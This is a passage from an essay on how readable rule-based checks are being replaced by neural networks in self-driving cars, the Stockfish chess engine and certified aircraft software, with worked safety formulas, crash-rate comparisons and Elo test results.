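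An *end-to-end* system replaces these modules with one neural network that takes in images and outputs driving commands or a path. It can use details that no engineer thought to list, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, but it doesn't have to produce a list.

This difference matters most after a crash. Suppose a car hits a cyclist who came out from behind a parked van. A modular car's records may show that the cyclist never appeared on the list of detected objects, that the prediction module wrongly predicted the cyclist would stop, or that a planning rule made the car brake too gently. Each fault needs a different repair. For an end-to-end car, investigators have the video, the speed and the driving commands. They can alter the video, for instance by removing glare, and replay it through the same network to see whether the car would have braked. This may reveal what triggered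 the mistake, but investigators have to guess what to alter, and the records may not show whether the network detected the cyclist.

Any car can record who was in control, even if nobody can read its network. This information is important for deciding blame. Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden the car's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in a fatal crash.

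An incident with a Waymo robotaxi shows how a more detailed record can help investigators. The car stopped for a school bus and sent a human remote assistant the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Because the question and answer were in plain words, investigators could identify the human mistake within weeks, but they still had to find out why the car had needed help.

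### Tesla's removal of its driving code

Tesla made the most complete change from readable rules to a network. The company wrote in its release notes for FSD version 12 that a single end-to-end network for city streets replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*). Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla kept hand-written code for motorways until the end of September 2024, when the network replaced that too.

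During a test drive that InsideEVs described, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version 11 of the company's driving software had code specifically for roundabouts, and that version 12 handled them without any. On the same drive, the car rolled through a stop sign. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely. An engineer can check whether written code requires the car to stop completely at the line, and add that rule if it is missing. To correct a network that learned from human drivers who seldom stop completely, the engineer has to change its training and then test whether the car stops.

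Tesla gave up this advantage because the rules were hard to write. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Elluswamy said the company had found it really difficult to codify human values. For instance, a driver stuck behind a delivery van has to weigh the delay against the risk of crossing into oncoming traffic, and a rule that suits one street may be wrong on the next. The old code therefore had a large development tax. It probably had a performance tax too, but there seems to be no public test comparing versions 11 and 12 on the same roads to measure it.

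Tesla says it no longer uses readable rules to control how its cars drive. The cars presumably still use ordinary code for jobs such as recording data and handing control back to the driver.

### Waymo's object lists and validation layer

Waymo also uses large neural networks for most of the driving. Understanding AI argues that people exaggerate the contrast between Tesla's networks and Waymo's supposed hand-written rules. Its evidence includes EMMA, a Waymo research model that uses camera images to produce planned paths directly, along with lists of objects and parts of the road.

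*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's commercial system. Waymo trains the parts together, as in an end-to-end system, and they exchange information as *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. The networks also produce readable outputs, including objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these to check planned paths, run simulations and evaluate past driving.

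Waymo's object list does not show everything that influenced the car, because the planner also receives the embeddings. If the car swerves while the list shows an empty road, the reason may be in the embeddings. The list is still useful for diagnosis, but it explains the car's behavior less completely than the list in a strictly modular car, which was the planner's only source of information about other road users.

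A separate validation layer in the car then checks each planned path. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says that this layer compares paths with traffic laws and hard physical limits, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, which gives it a great deal of authority over the car. But Waymo also says that the layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A person could read a limit on braking force, but probably couldn't read how a learned component judges collision risk. Much of the benefit may come from having a second system that makes different mistakes, and neither system has to be readable for that.

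Waymo calls the validation layer non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has more driverless experience than anyone else, so its opinion deserves some weight, but Axios notes that stricter safety standards would also favour Waymo over newer rivals. Crash rates for the same car with and without the layer would be much better evidence.

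### Mobileye's safe following distance

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed a check that anyone can work out with a calculator. Its rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), appeared in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They define a safe distance from other vehicles, treat anything closer as a dangerous situation, and specify how the car must respond. For a car following another in the same lane, the safe distance is

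d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and 0.25 metres more by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 metres a second and needs 21² / 8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16, or 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres, which is about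 two seconds of driving at the original speed.

The formula compares only where the cars stop, but this is enough to rule out a collision along the way, because the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
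|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Front car is travelling at 15 m/s | 51.3 m |
| Object ahead is standing still | 65.4 m |

A longer gap has a performance tax because it takes up road space and makes other drivers more likely to cut in. If every car were 5 metres long and kept a gap of 40.4 metres, a lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour at this speed. With a gap of 22 metres, it could carry about 2,670. A developer who wanted faster trips could shorten the gap by assuming stronger braking, without changing the formula. An inspector would at least see that someone had changed the braking value from 4 to 6, whereas retraining can make a network follow more closely without leaving a readable change like this.

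*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS aims to guarantee that the car will not cause an accident, though the car may still be in one. If a lorry hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi has followed the rules. RSS assigns responsibility for a collision between two cars to the one that failed to respond as required.

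*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification to prove theorems about the safety of RSS. The paper covers cars travelling in the same direction and cars driving towards each other in one lane, where they share responsibility for stopping. With the same speeds and braking as before, two approaching cars would each need 65.4 metres to stop, so the safe distance would be about 131 metres. The proofs hold only if the cars respond and brake as assumed, which an icy road may prevent.

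They also depend on perception. The formula cannot check the distance and speed it receives, which in practice come largely from neural networks. If the network estimates that the front car is travelling at 20 metres a second when its true speed is 15, the rear car will accept a gap of 40.4 metres when it needs 51.3. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car does not calculate a safe distance to her. The program that moved the red block had the same limitation.

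When a developer applies RSS in full, the car must respond once the gap becomes unsafe, whatever the rest of the system has planned. RSS leaves the route, the lane and all driving outside dangerous situations to the planner, which can be a neural network.

### NVIDIA's two driving systems

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, keeps a larger conventional part. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and NVIDIA says a conventional safety system runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. According to the company's product page, the end-to-end side uses a vision-language-action model called Alpamayo, and the conventional side has its own safety-certified perception and planning. NVIDIA calls the whole product "dual-stack".

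Separate perception helps when the end-to-end network misses a pedestrian, because the conventional system may still detect her. A distance formula that relied on the end-to-end network's perception would be useless in that case. The conventional system's perception probably uses neural networks too, so a person can read the planning rules but not every step that produces their inputs.

It also matters which system has the final decision. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. This evaluator presumably determines when the conventional system takes over. If its rule is readable, an engineer can predict which system will be driving in a given situation. If the evaluator is a neural network, the handover is opaque even though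 the conventional system's code is readable.

Alpamayo can also write out its reasoning as it drives. A sentence about slowing for a cyclist would be easier to follow than a list of weights. But the explanation may not match what determined the braking, so it is weaker evidence than a rule that the car must obey.

### Waymo's crash rates

The best evidence on outcomes comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By September the service was open in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

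| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over the whole distance, this means about 180 crashes with an injury, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent. About three crashes caused serious injuries, compared with 58 expected. Although three is a small count, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

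Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human rates come from police records for passenger vehicles on similar roads. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and it gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. This weighting matters because the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

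The comparison also has to count the same thing on both sides. Across the United States, there are about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate, so comparing its fleet with the national crash rate would make it look about 1.7 times worse than it is.

Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and other researchers can reproduce the results from public data. But the figures for human drivers include drunk and exhausted people, so they do not show whether Waymo is safer than a careful human driver. Waymo could not adjust for time of day, and its main cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that nobody yet knows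 whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

Empty cars may also bias the comparison. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, so empty trips lower the robotaxis' injury rate without making their driving any safer. The similar fall in airbag crashes suggests that this explains only a small part of the difference.

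### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla has much less driverless experience. In July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). The total reached one million by early September (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026). In December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but that figure may include miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

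Zero incidents in 380,000 miles is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about 1.2 crashes over that distance and a roughly 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of having none. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, at 0.17 per million miles, so even a fleet with none would need about 18 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it beat the human rate. The 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December would not be enough, even if all of them were unsupervised.

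Critics have instead cited crash counts. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, then had eight crashes in its first two months. However, companies must report even very light contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A crash count is a poor measure of danger to people unless it comes with both the severity of the crashes and the miles driven.

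The severity of Tesla's crashes has been harder to judge. TechSpot reported in 2025 that the company heavily redacted its crash reports, while Waymo released much fuller data. Releasing crash data is a separate kind of transparency from readable code, since a company could publish complete crash records for a car whose network nobody can read.

On present evidence, Waymo's safety record is much better established than Tesla's, but it doesn't measure how much readable checks contribute. Waymo uses lidar (a laser scanner), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. The companies also operate in different places and have very different amounts of driverless experience. Any of these could explain a difference in crash rates. Waymo's results show that a car with a separate check can drive well enough to attract customers, so the performance tax of this hybrid is not prohibitive.

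### Investigations, recalls and rules

US regulators have intervened mostly after problems appeared on the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars ran red lights and broke other traffic laws with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In March 2026 it moved another investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to a stage that often precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD had failed to detect glare and other conditions that impaired its cameras, or had warned the driver only just before impact. Investigators could conclude this from the car's behaviour, without reading the network. Both cases concern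 supervised driving, in which a person is supposed to take over.

The Cybercab has no manual controls. NHTSA began examining it on 3 September 2026, the day commercial service started. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks what process and data Tesla relied on and whether Tesla treated some federal standards as not applicable.

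Waymo has had recalls too, including one of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update the software that handled school buses, but the NTSB is investigating further incidents from January 2026. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem. Even if readable outputs help engineers find a fault, it may still be hard to repair.

Waymo's response to flooded roads was simpler. From 20 April 2026, it used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars out of more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed its recall report (NHTSA, 2026). Rules about where and when a car may drive are easy to read, and Waymo could apply them before it finished repairing the software. Such rules may be the most useful readable control that remains,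 although they do not explain how the car drives where it is still allowed.

A United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles, and a parallel technical regulation gives countries a common standard. Both rely mainly on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads. The technical regulation also requires manufacturers to have a system for managing safety, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor it after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

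These accounts of the rules describe no requirement for driving code that people can read. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the technical regulation also doesn't set a single performance threshold. A manufacturer could therefore argue that an end-to-end network is safe by presenting enough good test results. But a readable check may make that argument easier. A developer who uses RSS can prove that the car will keep a safe distance if its measurements are correct, then concentrate testing on those measurements. The UN rules therefore probably add a little to e for readable designs in the buyer's choice rule given at the start.

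In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework. Regulators could still ask for more readability later, especially if crashes are hard to explain.

### Whether readable checks will last

The optimistic view is that readable checks survive because they are useful and take little computation. A computer can evaluate the RSS formula almost instantly. NVIDIA put a conventional system beside its new network, although it could have relied on the network alone. When a robotaxi has no human driver to blame, its operator also bears more of the cost of a crash, so it has a reason to pay for a backstop.

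The history of these systems better supports a pessimistic view. Tesla removed its written driving rules from city streets and then from motorways. Waymo replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and says that this lets data determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". Waymo's validation layer also uses AI, as does its *Critic*, which searches driving records for mistakes. Readable rules used to determine how the car drove, but where they remain, they mostly block a few of a network's choices or restrict where the car may drive.

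A check may also become harder to justify as the network improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a network plans a dangerous path once every million miles and the check catches nine out of ten of these. If the check also brakes needlessly ten times every million miles, it brakes needlessly about 11 times for each dangerous path it catches. If the network becomes a hundred times safer and the check stays the same, that number rises to about 1,100. Engineers will then be tempted to loosen the check, replace it with a learned one that makes fewer mistakes, or remove it. The developers of a leading chess engine eventually removed their readable evaluation.

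Even 1,100 needless stops may be worth it to prevent one death, provided the stops don't cause crashes. But the paying passenger notices every needless stop, and the person saved may be a pedestrian, so without liability or regulation the company will probably loosen the check too soon.

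## Chess engines and the loss of their readable evaluation

The chess engine Stockfish is a free program that chooses moves, and it wins most major tournaments between engines. Until 2020 it judged positions by rules that a chess player could read. A neural network then took over most of that work, and in 2023 the developers deleted the rules.

Chess engines operate under nearly pure competition. Developers can measure an engine's strength very precisely, and users can switch engines for free. A bad move injures nobody, and no law protects readable engines.

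### Searching moves and scoring positions

An engine tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its next moves and so on. It can't follow most lines to the end of the game, so it stops earlier and gives the position there a score, which is positive if White is better and negative if Black is. It then works backwards, assuming each player picks the move that leads to the best result for their side. This procedure is called minimax.

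Suppose White has two possible moves. Black's replies to the first lead to scores of +3 and −1, and the replies to the second lead to +2 and +1. Black would choose −1 after the first move and +1 after the second, so White should play the second. An engine that has already examined the second move can stop examining the first once it finds the reply that leads to −1, because White already has a better option. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, never changes the result.

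The number of lines still grows too fast to search them all. The Stockfish project estimates in its FAQ that a search of every line would reach only 8 to 10 half-moves (one player's turn each), even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish therefore drops unpromising moves, searches others less deeply and follows important ones, such as checks, further. In deep searches, version 15.1 considered an average of about 1.5 moves per position. Because Stockfish searches selectively, it sometimes misses a short checkmate.

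### The hand-written evaluation

The simplest way to score a position is to compare the total value of each side's pieces. *Chess*, a set of university course notes (Cafiero, 2026), gives the usual values of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A player with a queen against a rook and a bishop is ahead by 9 − (5 + 3) = 1.

Stockfish's developers added dozens of terms for features that players learn from books, such as exposed kings and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). Stockfish's 2022 source code gives each term one value for the middle game and one for the endgame, in the engine's own units. In the invented position below, the two sides have equal material and all unlisted terms cancel out.

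| Feature | Middle game | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White rook on a file with no pawns | +49 | +26 |
| White knight on an advanced square that a pawn protects | +54 | +34 |
| Undefended white piece under attack | −72 | −40 |
| Black passed pawn at the edge of the board, one step forward | −15 | −36 |
| Danger to White's king (320 danger points) | −25 | −20 |
| Danger to Black's king (640 danger points) | +100 | +40 |
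| Total | +91 | +4 |

White is clearly ahead in the middle game, mostly because Black's king is in danger, but that advantage would almost vanish in an endgame. The engine mixes the middle-game and endgame totals according to how many pieces remain. Halfway between the two phases, it would score the position at about +48, before some final adjustments.

Each poorly defended square around the king adds 183 danger points, and the total falls by 873 if the attacker has no queen. For the middle game, the code squares this total and divides by 4,096 to get the penalty, so doubling the danger quadruples the penalty. A chess player can understand and dispute these rules. Stockfish could also print each side's score for king safety, threats, passed pawns and other terms, so a user could look up why it rated White's position higher.

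### A network that updates after each move

In August 2020, Stockfish adopted the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which programmers had developed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network's inputs are basic facts about where the pieces stand. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, developers trained it on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions.

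Each input to the network represents a statement such as "the white king is on g1 and there is a black knight on e5". For every true statement, the first layer adds a column of weights to a running total for the king concerned. With 30 pieces on the board besides the kings, a full calculation adds 30 columns for each king. When a knight moves without capturing anything, one statement about each king becomes false and another becomes true, so the engine can subtract one column from each total and add another instead of starting again. It has to recalculate a king's total in full only when that king moves.

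The first layer contains most of the network's weights, so this saves a lot of work. When the developers switched the updates off in a 2023 version, its speed fell by 46% (Stockfish's *Useful data*). The remaining layers are small enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate a position in less than a microsecond. A graphics processor would be less suitable because it works best on large batches, whereas Stockfish's search needs scores one at a time.

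In the forum thread *Don't understand NNUE*, the programmer H. G. Muller points out that the first layer of an NNUE network is a piece-square table that depends on the king's position. Hand-written engines have long used such tables, for example to give a knight a bonus near the centre. But in the network, each entry is a long list of unnamed numbers, and the later layers combine them in ways that chess books don't describe.

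The network is also slower than the old rules. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, an engine using NNUE typically searches about half as many positions per second. It still plays much better, because its more accurate scores more than make up for the shallower search.

### What an Elo difference means

Developers state differences in strength in Elo points, which predict the result of a match. If one engine is d points stronger than another, its expected score per game is

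E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal engines each score 50%. An advantage of 10 points gives 51.4%, 100 points gives 64%, and 250 points gives 81%.

In one of the first official tests, the network played 60,000 games against the hand-written evaluation, winning 24,193, drawing 27,264 and losing 8,543. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 63.0%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 93 points.

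Elo differences also depend on how often games are drawn. An engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 has clearly outplayed its opponent, but its lead is only about 60 Elo. Testers often start from unbalanced openings to reduce the number of draws, which makes the Elo differences larger. Measuring small differences takes tens of thousands of games, which volunteers run on their computers through Fishtest, the project's testing system.

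### From written rules to a network

Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was the last major version to rely entirely on the hand-written evaluation. The network entered the development version on 6 August, and another change that day made the engine a hybrid. MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, proposed using the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. When one side is far ahead, a rough score is usually enough, and the old evaluation was faster. Stockfish 12, released in September, used this hybrid by default.

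| Comparison | Elo difference | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Network against hand-written rules, August 2020 | +93 and +89 | 63% |
| Hybrid against network alone, August 2020 | +18 in short games, +11 in longer ones | 53% and 52% |
| Version close to Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11 | +130 | 68% |
| Network alone against hybrid, July 2023 | −2.35, −1.74 and −1.70 | 49.7% |

The third result, which a user posted in Steppenwolf's forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, includes other improvements besides the network. In a later tournament of very fast games between releases, Stockfish gained between 207 and 242 Elo from version 7 to version 11, depending on the openings, and between 174 and 217 from version 11 to version 12.

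The gap can also be expressed as computing power, as Leike does for language models. In the thread *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, estimated that Stockfish 11 would have to run three to four times as fast to match Stockfish 12. By that estimate, the performance tax was 200% to 300%, far above the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The gap then widened, and the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network by the time the developers deleted it.

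### The upkeep of two systems

The hybrid needed repeated adjustment. Three days after it was introduced, Vizvezdenec (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926*, made the choice between the two evaluations depend on the number of pawns. In September, Geschwentner (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200921-0619*, changed the threshold again and rewrote the rules to make them clearer. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes another change, for positions that the old evaluation scored as winning but in which the engine only moved pieces back and forth. The engine now used the network more often as such moves accumulated.

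By 2022 the engine chose between its old evaluation and the network based on the material balance, the number of pieces, the search depth and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. If it chose the old evaluation and the score was below 297, it discarded that score and used the network instead. According to an estimate in a code comment, this arrangement added about 10 Elo.

In July 2023 Stockfish's developers removed the old evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their reasons. They had kept the code unchanged for five releases, hoping it would supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but it never did. It made up roughly a quarter of the engine's code and was used only for positions almost decided by a large difference in material. The developers saw little reason to keep maintaining it or to spend more effort on combining it with the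 network.

The developers tested the removal of the old evaluation code in three sets of 100,000 games. In the worst result, the simplified engine lost 2.35 Elo, or about 34 points below an even score per 10,000 games. An older estimate from the project put the value of a 1% increase in speed at about 2.1 Elo in short games, so running about 1% faster would make up the loss. The developers also expected the old code to matter less in longer games.

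So the readable part was still improving the engine slightly when the developers deleted it. In the choice rule introduced at the start, g was just below zero for the hybrid, so performance alone would have favoured keeping it. The development tax of maintaining a second system counted against it. The same tax could also lead companies to drop readable checks from other hybrids, such as self-driving cars, because they have to maintain a check however rarely it is needed.

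Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first release without the hand-written evaluation. It was up to 27 Elo stronger than Stockfish 16, so other improvements far outweighed the strength lost by removing that evaluation. It also used a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, the last ones the hand-written evaluation had handled. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, dropped the smaller network too because it had performed poorly in some positions.

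Some familiar chess ideas have returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added inputs showing which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added features for pairs of pawns. A person can understand these inputs, but training determines how much each one matters, and the network has no equivalent of the line of code that gave an undefended piece a penalty of 72.

### What users can still read

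The search is still ordinary code. A programmer can read the rules for dropping a move or examining a check more deeply, change one and measure the effect in Elo. Keeping the search readable sacrifices little playing strength, because a program is a natural way to express a search and the developers have no opaque alternative that is much stronger. A user in the forum thread *Classical Stockfish* noted that better search rules also tend to help whichever evaluation the engine uses. But nobody can follow a whole search by hand, since on the fastest computers it covers more than 500 million positions a second.

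A Stockfish score of +1 used to mean an advantage of about one pawn. Since version 15.1, it has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine in the project's standard test games. Users can learn more about the likely result from the new score, but nothing about the reasons for it.

Users can still get a different kind of explanation by asking Stockfish for several good moves instead of one, with the line of play it calculates after each. They can also play out a move they had considered and see how the opponent would answer it. In the project's tests, asking for two moves lowered Stockfish's rating by 97 Elo and asking for five lowered it by 235, because the engine had less time for the best move. The loss from showing five moves is nearly as large as the gap between the network and the old evaluation. It occurs only when users turn the option on, and even then Stockfish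 plays far better than any human.

### Who wanted the old evaluation

Some users protested. One argued in the thread *Bad idea of the community* that comparing the network's score with the old evaluation helped people understand the network. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), the user syzygy disagreed, writing that the old evaluation had always produced typical computer play. If the network broke old principles and won, syzygy added, students could rewrite the textbooks. The user amchess answered that the old evaluation's terms corresponded to the strategic ideas of Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion.

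The printed terms were probably less useful than they seemed. They explained the score of the position on the board, but Stockfish chose its move by comparing millions of later positions. A user who read that White's king was in danger still didn't know which line of play led the engine to retreat a bishop.

Stockfish's developers, who compete for strength and maintain the engine themselves, decided to drop the readable evaluation. Most users can't notice the difference between two engines that both easily beat the world champion, and those who wanted explanations in order to learn chess might gladly have accepted a loss of 250 Elo. They can still run an old version, but it will not improve unless somebody maintains it. In late 2020 the website Lichess offered Stockfish 12 without the network for analysis on users' own computers, probably because of the limits of web browsers rather than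 any demand for readable rules.

A wrong score in chess can at most lose a game, and the test results already included those losses. If wrong scores could hurt people, the developers would also have had to ask whether a second, readable evaluation prevented enough harm to justify maintaining a quarter of their code.

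## Aircraft software and the certification of traceable code

Stockfish's developers were free to delete their readable evaluation. An aircraft maker can't drop a costly safety practice so easily, because a regulator must approve the flight control software before the maker can sell the aircraft, and every competitor faces the same rule. If regulation can keep a costly design in use, we should see it in aircraft software.

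### From a requirement to a tested line

DO-178C, released in 2011 by the American industry body RTCA, is the main standard for aircraft software. It sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. Level A, the strictest, covers software whose failure could prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* covers everyone who develops software for type-certified aircraft, so a supplier can't undercut the others by skipping the work.

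At Level A, engineers must trace every line of code to a written requirement. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew of a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A detailed requirement might be to sound the warning if the left or right sensor measures an angle above 14 degrees. A programmer writes one line, `warn = left > 14 or right > 14`, and records which requirement it fulfils. A tester then writes tests from the requirement, not the code, because tests based on the code would not reveal what the programmer had left out. If a line traces to no requirement, engineers must delete it or write down and test the requirement that justifies it.

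The tests must also achieve *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Every decision in the code has to come out both true and false, every condition in it has to be both true and false, and each condition has to change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. The stall warning has two conditions and needs three tests:

| Test | Left sensor above 14 | Right sensor above 14 | Warning |
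|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left sensor, and tests 1 and 3 only in the right. The first two produce both outcomes of the decision, but a program that ignored the right sensor would pass them and fail the third.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports about 20,000 decisions in five airborne systems. Four fifths had a single condition, but two decisions had 36 or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs about 37 tests, while trying all 69 billion combinations would take 22 years at 100 tests a second. The tutorial describes DO-178B, which, like its successor DO-178C, required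 MC/DC only at Level A.

### What certification adds to the cost

Companies rarely publish their certification costs. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, measured one part of them, the extra testing time, for software that controls the orientation of a scientific satellite. They tested the roughly 6,000 lines of code against the requirements, then added the tests needed for MC/DC coverage. The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time, making testing about two thirds longer. The code that the first tests had missed mostly handled failures, such as a broken magnetometer, and the added tests found important errors that the first tests could not have detected.

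Estimates for whole projects vary widely. Hilderman (2014), a consultant in this field, says in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* that DO-178B raised software certification costs by 20–40% and that DO-178C can raise them further. Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, who worked with Airbus Helicopters on software for the NH90 helicopter, report that certification accounts for most of the development effort and cost. According to Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?*, the avionics maker Rockwell Collins found that its certification costs had exceeded its product development costs for the first time, partly because it needed approval in several countries.

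Taken literally, the last two reports mean that certification roughly doubled the cost of these products, or more. The true tax is smaller, because a careful company would do some of this testing anyway. Certification is still a heavy development tax in Leike's sense, and it also delays release.

### Why a trained network fits badly

If an engineer replaces the stall rule with a neural network trained on recorded flights, a requirement can describe what the whole network should do, but not why its 4,000th weight is 0.37 instead of 0.36. Each weight affects the output in many situations, so engineers can't assign individual weights to requirements. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down, and that it is inseparable from the training data and the learning process. The US Federal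 Aviation Administration (FAA) writes on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would be easy to achieve for a neural network but almost worthless, because the tests could cover every line of code without showing whether the weights, which determine the network's output, are any good. The program that runs a typical network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Its main decision has one condition, whether a number is negative, and one run would probably exercise both outcomes.

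### Collision avoidance as a very large table

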